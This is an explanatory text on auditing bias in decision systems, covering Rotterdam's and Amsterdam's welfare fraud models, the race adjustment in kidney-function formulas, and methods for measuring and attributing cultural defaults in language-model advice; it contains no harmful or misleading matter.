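Category analysis also depends on who does it. El Aazani and colleagues, an independent commission that included two people from ombudsman's offices and a city alderman, judged 17 of Rotterdam's variables one at a time. They accepted six, including age, missed appointments and type of household, and rejected eleven, including sex, number of children, low literacy and professional appearance. Their reasons included the risk of indirect discrimination, subjectivity and the lack of a real connection to the purpose of the check.

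They accepted type of household because it affects how much benefit a person is due. Van Schie and colleagues see the city's interest in who lives with whom as continuing a long history of policing families. Both views can be right, since an input can be relevant to the rules and also intrusive. The commission also said it would allow more variables if the checks were meant to help people. Low literacy, for example, could identify people likely to make mistakes on the forms.

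The city tried to turn such judgements into a procedure for a successor model. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) describes a plan to compare every input with protected characteristics such as sex, origin and age. Staff would exclude any input with a correlation of 0.3 or more, examine those between 0.25 and 0.3 more closely, and then read each input's name and description for connections not found statistically. Under this plan, age would be a warning sign, although the commission had no objection to it.

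Checking inputs one at a time can miss what they reveal together. If $k$ inputs are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of $r$ with group membership, the best linear combination of them has a correlation of

$$R = r\sqrt{k}$$

Ten inputs that each had a correlation of 0.2 would all pass the city's test, but their combined correlation would be 0.63. A later step in the plan could catch this, because staff compare the people selected with all recipients. If women are 40% of recipients, they should be 40% of those selected. This requires equal flag rates even where base rates differ, which has the drawbacks described earlier. Amsterdam's later model used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the model's designers knew some could still be proxies.

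### Race in the kidney formula

Medicine has a well-known case in which the disputed category was written openly into a formula. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidneys. The formula that Levey and colleagues published in 2009, in *A New Equation to Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate*, had the form

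$$\text{eGFR} = g(\text{creatinine, age, sex}) \times 1.159^{B}$$

where $B$ is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for anyone else. Two patients with the same blood test, age and sex could thus get results 16% apart.

The stated grounds were direct measurements of kidney filtration in the mostly American studies behind the formula. Black participants' kidneys filtered better on average than those of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle.

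Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, questioned that explanation and warned that the adjustment could delay specialist care and transplants. Other critics pointed out that race is a poor measure of muscle mass, and that the formula didn't specify how to classify a patient with one Black parent. Studies in several African countries found that the formula worked better without the adjustment.

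In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when her eGFR falls to 20. With the race adjustment, a Black patient reached 20 only when her unadjusted eGFR had fallen to $20/1.159$, or 17.3. If that figure was falling by 3 points a year, she started waiting about 11 months later than a White patient with the same blood tests.

In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new formula that does not use race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared the estimates from different formulas with direct measurements. The table shows the median error in eGFR points, where a plus sign means the formula overestimated kidney function.

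| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, with the race adjustment deleted | –7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | –3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the adjustment without refitting the formula would have nearly doubled the error for Black patients. Removing race from the bowel cancer models posed a similar danger. Refitting the formula spread the error across both groups. For Black patients, the new error is about as large as the old one but in the opposite direction, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between the two formulas. The old error delayed treatment, while the new one can lead doctors to lower a drug dose unnecessarily or turn away a healthy kidney donor.

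The US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients whose place on the waiting list the old formula had delayed. By March 2024, more than 14,300 had received credit for extra waiting time, two years on average, according to the Associated Press. Because donated kidneys are scarce, moving these patients up the list made others wait longer.

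The size of the adjustment depended on which participants supplied the data, and the African studies suggest that it could have been close to 1 with different participants. Better measurement also helps, since Inker and colleagues found smaller differences between racial groups when they combined creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle.

Dividing patients into Black people and everyone else was a cultural decision. Muscle mass and diet also affect creatinine, and researchers could have tried to measure those directly, but American medicine already sorted patients by race. In a clinic in Ghana, nearly every patient would be in the same category, so the adjustment would raise almost everyone's result by 16%.

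## Testing language models for cultural defaults

A language model that gives advice may have no form or formula for an auditor to read. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad while her parents need care. She hasn't said how much career and family matter to her, but any advice has to give them some weight. A *cultural default* is the set of values a model's advice reflects when the user hasn't stated any.

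A cultural default differs from missing knowledge, because a model may contain plenty of information about families who expect the eldest child to stay and still advise everyone to leave. It also differs from stereotyping, in which the model infers from a user's nationality that she holds the views stereotypically attributed to her compatriots.

An auditor can tell these problems apart by changing the prompt. She first asks for advice without naming a country, which shows the model's default. She then tests its knowledge by asking what most people in Japan, for example, think about the question. Finally, she tests for stereotyping by asking for advice again, adding that the user is Japanese, and comparing the change in the advice with Japanese people's survey answers. If the model describes Japanese opinion correctly but greatly exaggerates it in its advice, the model is stereotyping.

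The medical tests described earlier checked whether recommendations varied with the patient's background. They can't detect a cultural default, because a model that gives everyone the same advice would pass even if that advice suited people in only a few countries.

### Comparing answers with national surveys

A common test uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about family, religion, politics and morals. Social scientists use ten of these questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, which put more weight on personal freedom and tolerance. Questions for the traditional–secular axis cover the importance of God, abortion, national pride and respect for authority, according to *Inglehart's values*.

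Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five models with downloadable weights on this map. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model the ten questions, with the answers coded as in the survey. Repeat them with the respondent described in slightly different words, such as "average person" or "world citizen".
2. Convert each answer to standard units, using the average and spread of people's answers.
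3. Combine the ten results with the weights that produced the map, rescale them, and average the positions over the different wordings.
4. Measure the distance from the model to each country.

In symbols,

$$s_k = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_{kj}\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad d = \sqrt{(m_1-c_1)^2+(m_2-c_2)^2}$$

Here $x_j$ is the model's answer to question $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of people's answers, and $w_{kj}$ is the question's weight on axis $k$. Rescaling $s_1$ and $s_2$ gives the model's final position, $(m_1, m_2)$. The country's position is $(c_1, c_2)$.

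Suppose a model is at (2.0, 0.5) and a country is at (–1.0, –0.75). They are 3 units apart on one axis and 1.25 on the other, so the cultural distance is $\sqrt{9 + 1.5625}$, or 3.25. If the auditor adds "You are a citizen of [country]" to the prompt and the model's answers move to (0.2, –0.25), the distance falls to 1.3.

When Eren and colleagues named no country, all five models were close together on the self-expression side of the map, near Western countries and away from many of the others. These positions are better evidence of bias than the models' average distances from all the countries, which ranged from 2.2 to 3.2. A large average distance isn't evidence of bias by itself, because no single point can be close to every country.

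Reducing ten answers to two numbers can hide mistakes. If two questions have equal weight, and a model's answer is one standard deviation too high on the first and one standard deviation too low on the second, the errors cancel out. Ten questions are also a narrow basis for judging a culture. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 questions and 13 combinations of language and country. Even a long questionnaire can't show what a model would advise in a conversation.

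### An average is not a person

People within a country disagree a great deal. In Australia, 57% of respondents said greater respect for authority would be a good thing, 30% didn't mind and 11% thought it would be bad, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the survey data. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) found that profiles of survey respondents could explain only about a tenth of the variation in answers within a country. The profiles were about 60 words long and covered age, sex, religion, trust in others and general outlook.

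Suppose a model's advice is at $m$ on some scale of values, and people in a country have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average squared mismatch between the advice and a user's own values is

$$(m-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Moving the advice to the national average removes only the first term. If $\sigma$ is 1.2, this removes 61% of the mismatch when the model is 1.5 points from the average, but only 15% when it is 0.5 points away. Survey distance is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a model suits a country's users as a group, but a poor guide to answering any one of them. To fit the advice to one user, the conversation can include a question about what that user cares about.

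Matching a country's average isn't always desirable either. One survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei reports an average of 3.44 in Kenya. GPT-4o, asked to answer as each respondent would, gave the same answer for every respondent in every country. That is a failure if the task is to predict Kenyan opinion, but few people would want the model's advice on marriage to reflect the Kenyan average. An auditor has to decide which questions a model should answer differently in different countries before counting its distance from a country's average as a fault.

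### Scoring advice on personal dilemmas

Auditors can also test the advice itself. They write dilemmas on which cultures tend to differ, collect a model's advice, and have judges score it from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). They then subtract a survey-based score for a country's values, so a positive result means the advice is more individualist than people in that country.

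*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) reports an audit of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given ten dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and care for ageing parents, presented as coming from users in ten countries. For nine countries, each dilemma had three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence naming the country, and in English with that sentence. For the United States, each had one version, in English with no country named. Two other language models scored the 840 responses. The paper gives the number of languages as seven, but its table lists nine.

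The average gap was +0.76. It was +1.85 for Nigeria and –0.43 for Japan, the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey score. Jeripity Venkata concludes that all three models favour Western individualism and treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype. The table uses averages of the paper's scores to show how some of the gaps arise.

| Country | Advice | Survey | Gap |
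|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | –0.4 |

Nigerian and Japanese users got similar advice, with scores 0.23 apart. The two countries' survey scores differ by 2.06, so the survey scores account for nearly all of the contrast between the countries. The paper also names India as one of the two countries with the largest gaps, but the gaps for Russia and China are larger.

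A more serious problem with the survey scores is that most of them are mislabelled in the audit. For the two marriage dilemmas, the audit uses Q45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but Q45 is the question on respect for authority that divided Australians. According to IHSN, Q75, the audit's measure of attitudes to gender, asks about confidence in universities, and Q31, its measure of obedience, asks whether men make better business executives than women. Ziaei's list of survey questions gives Q71, the audit's measure of deference to authority, as confidence in the government. Of the five questions, only the one on religion matches its label.

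The wrong question numbers seem to be more than misprints. If Q45 measured acceptance of divorce, Germans (2.35) would be slightly less accepting of it than Indians (2.39), which is hard to believe. The largest gap for any topic, +1.85 for women's careers after marriage, therefore seems to compare career advice with trust in universities. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o check which survey topic suited each dilemma, and it largely agreed with the audit's choices. But that check used the topics' names, so it couldn't reveal that the question numbers were wrong.

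### What the advice scores can still show

The +0.76 has no clear meaning without valid survey scores, but the advice scores don't depend on the survey. In English, the average advice score was 4.23 when no country was named. Adding a sentence that the user was from India lowered it to 3.05, and naming Japan lowered it to 3.50, while naming Germany raised it slightly, to 4.40. The models' default advice was thus much closer to their advice for Germans than to their advice for Indians. This comparison measures a default without a survey, although each average comes from only 30 responses.

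The dilemmas may exaggerate the default because the users in them often say what they want. A student hates the degree his parents chose, and a newly married woman doesn't want to give up her career. Advice that supports them counts as individualist, but it may only reflect a tendency to side with the user. An auditor could check by writing a mirror image of each dilemma, in which the user wants the family's option and friends press for independence. If the advice scores $a$ in the original and $b$ in the mirror image, then

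$$\text{default} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{siding with the user} = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If the scores were 4.2 and 2.2, the default would be their average, 3.2, which is close to neutral. Most of the apparent individualism would then come from the model siding with the user.

The scoring could also be biased. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, and both judges may share the biases of the models they scored. If a judge scores everything half a point too high, the average is wrong but comparisons between countries still hold. However, the judges knew which country each user was supposed to come from, which could have distorted those comparisons.

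The audit happens to contain a check on this. In the version with no country named, "Nigerian" users asked in English, so their prompts were identical to the American ones. The judges gave the advice an average of 4.17 when they thought the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they thought the user was American, so the user's supposed country evidently made little difference to their scores here. A third of the Nigerian responses came from these prompts, which gave the models no sign that the user was Nigerian and so no reason to adapt.

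People from each country could score a sample of the advice without being told who it was for, but they might still guess from the names and wording. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. They trained a classifier to identify the original language of cultural details in stories and news articles. Its accuracy fell substantially when they translated the details into English, and again when they hid the names. An auditor can take the same two steps before scoring, to check that the scores reflect the content of the advice.

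### Offering equally sensible options

A default can also appear in choices that have no right answer, such as what to serve at a family meal. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, published in September, tested six models on 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question offered four sensible options, each from a different one of 12 cultures, without saying which culture it came from. The test works like this:

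1. Ask each question in neutral terms, with no hint about where the user lives.
2. Repeat it with the options in four different orders, because models may prefer a particular position.
3. For each culture, divide the number of times the model chose its option by the number of times that option appeared.
4. Convert these rates to shares that add up to 100%, and compare them with an equal share for every culture.

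If $r_c$ is the rate for culture $c$, its share is

$$p_c = \frac{r_c}{\sum_{c'} r_{c'}}$$

An equal split among the 12 cultures would give each 8.3%. On average, the models gave the UK 18.2% and the US 17.0%, which is 35% of the total between them. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 3.0% each. All six models favoured the UK and the US, to varying degrees.

Arora and colleagues define zero bias as equal shares, which is a value judgement. Equal shares give the UK the same weight as China, which has about 20 times as many people. Indonesia and West Java, one of its provinces, count as separate cultures. The questions were all in English, so it may also have been reasonable to guess that the user was British or American. One could instead aim for shares that match the world's population or a particular service's users. If 35% of those users lived in the UK and the US, a 35% share for the two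 countries would be about right.

The measurements are still useful to someone who rejects equal shares as a goal. Arora and colleagues summarise the imbalance with a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $q_c$ is the share that culture $c$ should get. They set every $q_c$ to 1/12 and got results from 0.124 for Gemma 3n E4B to 0.197 for DeepSeek V3.2, where 0 means a perfect match. Anyone who prefers another target can replace 1/12 with it and reuse the same choices. Auditors should state their target and explain why they chose it.

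### When the wording hints at a culture

Users rarely state their nationality, but their language may suggest it. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) had six models pick 20 restaurants from lists of 100 American and 100 Indian ones. They asked 30 questions, such as where to find a good place to eat, in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. They drew new lists 20 times so the results wouldn't depend on particular restaurants.

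Llama 3.1 70B picked an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in American English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. The smaller Llama model shifted by 2 to 3 restaurants. Mistral Small 3.1 picked about 3 more for Indian English but showed no significant increase for the mixture, and gpt-oss-120b showed no significant shift for either.

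The user didn't ask for either kind of food, so a shift of this kind might help one who misses home cooking and annoy one who wanted a burger. The versions of a question also differed in content as well as dialect. In one example, the American user asks for "a good place to eat", while the user who mixes in Hindi says they are dying of hunger and want tasty food. An auditor could separate dialect from content by having several bilingual people write each version and checking whether the shift appears in all of them.

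Prompting a model in a country's language doesn't necessarily bring its answers closer to the values of the country's people. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, when the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. Neither result would be significant after correction for testing three models. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that what models treat as politically neutral depends on the language of the prompt. Across 16 languages, these differences had no significant correlation with the speakers' survey values on any of the 11 topics compared. With only 16 languages, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or higher to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests, so weaker relationships could exist.

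### Correcting a default with a prompt

The easiest correction is to tell the model whom it is advising. Eren and colleagues compared the fixed sentence "You are a citizen of [country]" with instructions written by software. The software used a language model to propose instructions, tested them on some of the countries, and kept the one with the smallest average cultural distance. They then measured the distance for countries the software had not used. The table shows the average distances. The software-written instructions in it come from the stronger of two optimisation methods, with a large model proposing them.

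| Model | No country named | Fixed sentence | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The fixed sentence helped all five models, and the optimised instruction did better on four of them. When a very small model proposed the instructions, optimisation clearly beat the fixed sentence only on Llama 4. The benefit also varied by country. For gpt-oss-120b, the optimised instruction reduced the distance by 4.29 for Jordan but only 0.14 for the United States, which was already close to the model's default. Both figures include results for countries used to write the instructions.

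Eren and colleagues held back some countries for testing, but no questions. The software could therefore have found instructions that suit these ten survey questions and do little for other requests. A stronger test would optimise the instructions on some questions, measure the distance on others, and check whether the model's advice on dilemmas changes too.

Arora and colleagues are more pessimistic about prompting. When they told models where the user lived and asked for a locally appropriate choice, the models chose that culture's option 50% to 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But the paper reports that the gap between four favoured cultures (the UK, the US, South Korea and China) and three neglected ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam) grew in all six models, from an average of about 0.11 to 0.17.

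The two gaps don't seem to be in the same units. The gap without a prompt compares each culture's share of the models' choices, and these shares add up to 100% across all 12 cultures. Because each question has four options, a culture's share is about a third of the rate at which models chose its option when it was available. The UK's 18% share means that models chose the British option about 55% of the time when it was available. Arora and colleagues report that naming the UK raised this rate by 44 to 58 points, which would take some models past 100%, so they appear to have subtracted a share from a rate.

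If the gap with a prompt is also a difference in rates, prompting narrowed the gap from about 30 points to about 17 and raised Northern Nigeria's option from about 9% to 41%. That is still a poor result for Northern Nigerians, because the models ignored their stated location more often than not, but it isn't a reason to avoid prompting.

Arora and colleagues also gave models a one-line cultural fact about every option, and the models' choices hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the default is deeply entrenched. But facts about four cultures give no reason to prefer one over another when the user's location is unknown, so a model without a strong default might not have changed its choices either.

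Another approach is to ask the model for the range of opinion in a country instead of one typical answer. Ziaei asked GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was for a given profile, then drew answers from those estimates. Answers to the question about wife-beating, which hadn't varied at all before, now varied almost exactly as much as people's. But answers on the importance of family, where people nearly all agree, varied twice as much as people's. Accuracy for individual respondents also fell by 12 percentage points. When giving advice, a model could describe two or three common views and let the user choose, but this study didn't test that.

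### Training text, raters and guidelines

In pretraining, a model first learns from a large body of text. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers or on judgements of which answers are good. Cultural defaults could come from the mix of text, the people who rate answers, or the developer's written guidelines for the model's behaviour.

The training text is an obvious possible cause. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that 42% of a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, was in English, followed by Russian at 6.5%. But companies select and filter the text they use, and the makers of the best-known models don't publish the final mix. Arora and colleagues attribute the favoured position of the UK and the US to an imbalance in training data, but they compared finished models, which also differ in raters and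 guidelines.

The best way to test the raters' role is to keep them the same and change the model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They studied *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between answers and score new answers during post-training. They gave ten existing reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and examined how they scored possible replies. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

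Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same human preferences and settings for both. The difference remained, so the raters can't have caused it. It also existed between the original models before any post-training. Training on more comparisons reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 mostly removed it. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

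Pretraining can affect which values a model rewards, even when the raters are the same. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the mix of text from that of the developer's other choices in pretraining, such as the model's design. It also doesn't directly test for national cultural bias. Meta and Google are both American companies, and a preference for "love" over "freedom" is only loosely related to how a model would advise an Indian family.

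Ziaei followed one model through post-training. The model had to answer six survey questions as people from 12 countries would, and Ziaei measured how much of the real variation in opinion it reproduced:

$$\text{retained spread} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's answers}}{\text{standard deviation of people's answers}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's. The table compares five Western countries with seven others.

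| Stage of training | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before post-training | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on tasks with checkable results | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap between the two groups of countries appeared when developers trained the model on example answers, before they used any ratings comparing answers, so those ratings didn't create the gap in this model. Raters may still have influenced it indirectly, because the example answers could include some written by other models that had learned from ratings.

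The first two rows are hard to compare directly because the original model can't hold a conversation. Ziaei gave it plain text to complete and gave the later versions a chat prompt, so some of the change may come from the format. The original model's answers also varied more than people's did and were right only about half the time, so its equal spread across countries may partly come from answers that were equally random for each country. The study measured how well a model imitates different people, which could get worse without any change in the advice it gives by default.

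Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on situations where a user's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Llama moved furthest towards the user's preference and Qwen moved slightly towards it, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norm. Something in each developer's post-training evidently affects the direction, but the comparison can't show whether it was the examples, the raters or the guidelines, because companies change all of them together.

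The evidence for guidelines as a cause is the weakest. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's written principles, which include respect for personal autonomy, help explain why Claude's advice was so individualist. But GPT-5.4, whose developer has its own guidelines, had almost the same gap (+0.92, versus +0.89 for Claude). Either the two sets of guidelines have similar effects or the cause is something else that the models share.

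A developer could settle this by post-training one pretrained model twice, with the same examples and raters but different guidelines. To compare all three possible causes, it could train eight models, one for each combination of two mixes of text, two groups of raters and two sets of guidelines. None of these studies did this. A much cheaper first step would be to ask raters in Lagos and Los Angeles to compare the same pairs of answers to the dilemmas. If both groups nearly always prefer the same answer, replacing one group with the other would do little to change the default.

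## Dividing a disparity among the sources

Developers can test every combination of suspected faults in any decision-support system, not just in a language model. Testing two faults takes only four versions of the system, but teams often skip this step. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda, observes that practitioners often pick a correction ad hoc, such as deleting sensitive attributes or changing the mix of the data. It describes starting instead from the unfair result and searching the choices made at every stage for those that contributed to it.

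### Four versions of one system

Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly flags honest claimants in group B more often than those in group A, with false positive rates 12 percentage points apart. An auditor suspects two faults. The training records include only claims that somebody once found suspicious. The target is a caseworker's opinion that a claim looked odd, although the agency cares about whether the benefit was wrong. She rebuilds the software three times:

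1. She uses records of randomly chosen claims and keeps the old target.
2. She goes back to the old records and changes the target to whether an investigation found a wrong benefit.
3. She makes both changes.

She tests all four versions on the same claims and against the same reference standard. Otherwise she couldn't tell a change in the software from a change in the standard.

| Version | Gap in false positive rates |
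|---|---|
| As built | 12 points |
| Better data | 9 points |
| Better target | 6 points |
| Both | 1 point |

Better data removes 3 points of the disparity if she makes that change first (12 to 9), but 5 points if she has already changed the target (6 to 1). The better target removes 6 points if it comes first (12 to 6) and 8 if it comes after the data (9 to 1). Each change removes more once the other is in place, because random claims help less while their labels still record caseworkers' suspicions, and a better target helps less while ordinary claimants are missing from the records.

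Neither order is more correct than the other, so the usual solution is to average them:

$$\text{data} = \frac{(12-9)+(6-1)}{2} = 4 \qquad \text{target} = \frac{(12-6)+(9-1)}{2} = 7$$

That leaves 1 point unexplained. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out what a group achieves together. For $n$ possible changes, let $G(S)$ be the gap after making the set of changes $S$. The share of change $i$ is

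$$\sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[G(S) - G(S \cup \{i\})\bigr]$$

Three changes require eight versions, and ten require 1,024, so auditors with many changes to test usually estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which the changes can be made.

The averages help apportion responsibility, but they can mislead a team choosing a repair. If the agency can make only one repair, it should compare the effects of each change alone: changing the target removes 6 points from the gap, and changing the data removes 3. If it will make both, the order doesn't matter. An audit should therefore publish all four gaps along with the averages.

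It should also give their margins of error. If each gap has an independent margin of ±2 points, each averaged share also has a margin of ±2. The target's share is 3 points larger than the data's, with a margin of about ±2.8, so the auditor has barely enough evidence to say that the target matters more. The 2 extra points that disappear only when she makes both changes have a margin of ±4 and could be due to chance. Testing every version on the same claims usually narrows these margins.

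### Better than what?

The shares also depend on which data or design the auditor treats as better. In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed a way to divide credit or blame between a learning algorithm and its training data. Their 2021 revision gives the example of software that turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a photo of a white man, which led to a public argument over whether the data or the design was at fault.

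In one experiment, researchers trained a simple model to tell men from women using 1,000 photos, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. The model was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. They calculated that the algorithm accounted for 22.1 of those points and the data for only 0.8.

This result comes mostly from the choice of comparison, so it is weaker evidence against the developers than it seems. Yona and colleagues compared the model with a "perfectly fair" one, such as a program that gives everyone the same answer and therefore has no gap, whatever its training data. The algorithm's share then equals the real model's average gap when trained on random subsets of the photos, from very small ones to the full set. All these subsets come from the same unbalanced collection, so the calculation doesn't test how training on balanced photos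 would affect the gap.

The model also relied on features from a network that other researchers had trained on more than 200,000 face images. Any skew in those images counts toward the algorithm's share of the disparity, although more varied images might have fixed it. The values for individual photos suggest that the data mattered, since photos of Black women reduced the gap most and photos of men tended to widen it.

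An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the system with an alternative the team could have built. A finding such as "better data accounts for 4 points" is hard to interpret unless she states which records she used instead.

### When rebuilding cannot remove an assumption

An auditor can sometimes test a cultural assumption as she would any other choice. If a form records who lives at an address and for how long, she can redefine "household", rebuild the software and measure the gap again. Often she can't, because the form didn't include the necessary question or because the assumption is part of the answers used to judge the software. In the earlier housemate example, investigators counted a relative on a long visit as an unreported housemate, a judgement that neither better data nor a better target would change.

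She can instead leave the four versions as they are and measure them again under a different standard. Suppose people from group B help to write one, and experts use it to re-judge the test claims:

| Standard | As built | Better data | Better target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's | 12 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Group B's | 15 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

The two repairs remove almost the whole gap under the agency's standard but less than half of it under group B's. The 3-point difference between 12 and 15 can't be treated as a cultural share, because the two rows count different people as wrongly flagged. The 1 point left over in the first row doesn't measure culture either, since it could come from chance, the threshold or an untested input. The auditor should report both rows and explain where the two standards differ.

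The data can't show which standard is right. Baumann illustrates this with a simulated bank whose records show men repaying loans more often than women. In one version of the simulation, the difference is real and results from past discrimination, such as unequal incomes. In the other, men and women are equally creditworthy, but men get easier repayment conditions, so the records understate how reliable women are. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which builds on the same simulation, notes that the two kinds of label bias are mathematically equivalent there. They have separate names only because their causes differ.

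The right correction still depends on whether the difference in repayment is real or an error in the records. When the records understated women's creditworthiness, most of the corrections that Baumann tested failed because they relied on the faulty labels, but removing the sex column or approving men and women at equal rates worked. When the difference was real, equal approval rates made the predictions less accurate. To tell which case it faces, the bank would need evidence from outside its records, such as the conditions it gave each borrower.

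### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare-screening model shows how hard it is to divide a disparity when nobody has built all the necessary versions of it. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworkers' screening, flag fewer people, and find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged.

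Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). These were a poor sample of ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

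The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. Its 15 features included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

That threshold looks cautious, but the unusual training cases make it much less so. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance among them. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating and nothing else differs, the odds at that score become

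$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

This is a chance of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with a real chance above 56%. The calculation is rough because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true share.

### The first model

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

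| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The *false positive share* is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, including those who made errors. The city chose to equalise this measure so that people in each group would be equally likely to be investigated needlessly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on efficiency. The model was slightly harder on Dutch applicants by that measure, but harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three.

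The city's choice is easy to defend to the public, but it has a weakness when the labels are in doubt. If $p$ is the share of a group whose applications are labelled worth investigating, then

$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

Solving for $p$ gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Both are far above 7%, so these results don't describe ordinary applicants. The groups were 18 points apart on the false positive rate but only 4 points apart on the city's measure because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants was labelled as worth investigating, which left fewer who could count as wrongly flagged.

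Prejudiced labels can therefore make the model look fairer. If reviewers judged 5 of every 18 mistaken flags on non-Dutch applicants to be justified, that group's false positive share would fall from about 18% to 13%, just below the Dutch figure.

### How reweighting works

The city tried to fix the skew by changing how much each training record counted. It gave more weight to Western applicants labelled worth investigating and to non-Western applicants labelled not worth it, and less weight to the other two combinations. A standard formula for such weights appears in Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*:

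$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

The numerator is how common a combination would be if the label had nothing to do with the group, and the denominator is how common it really is. The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented records:

| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
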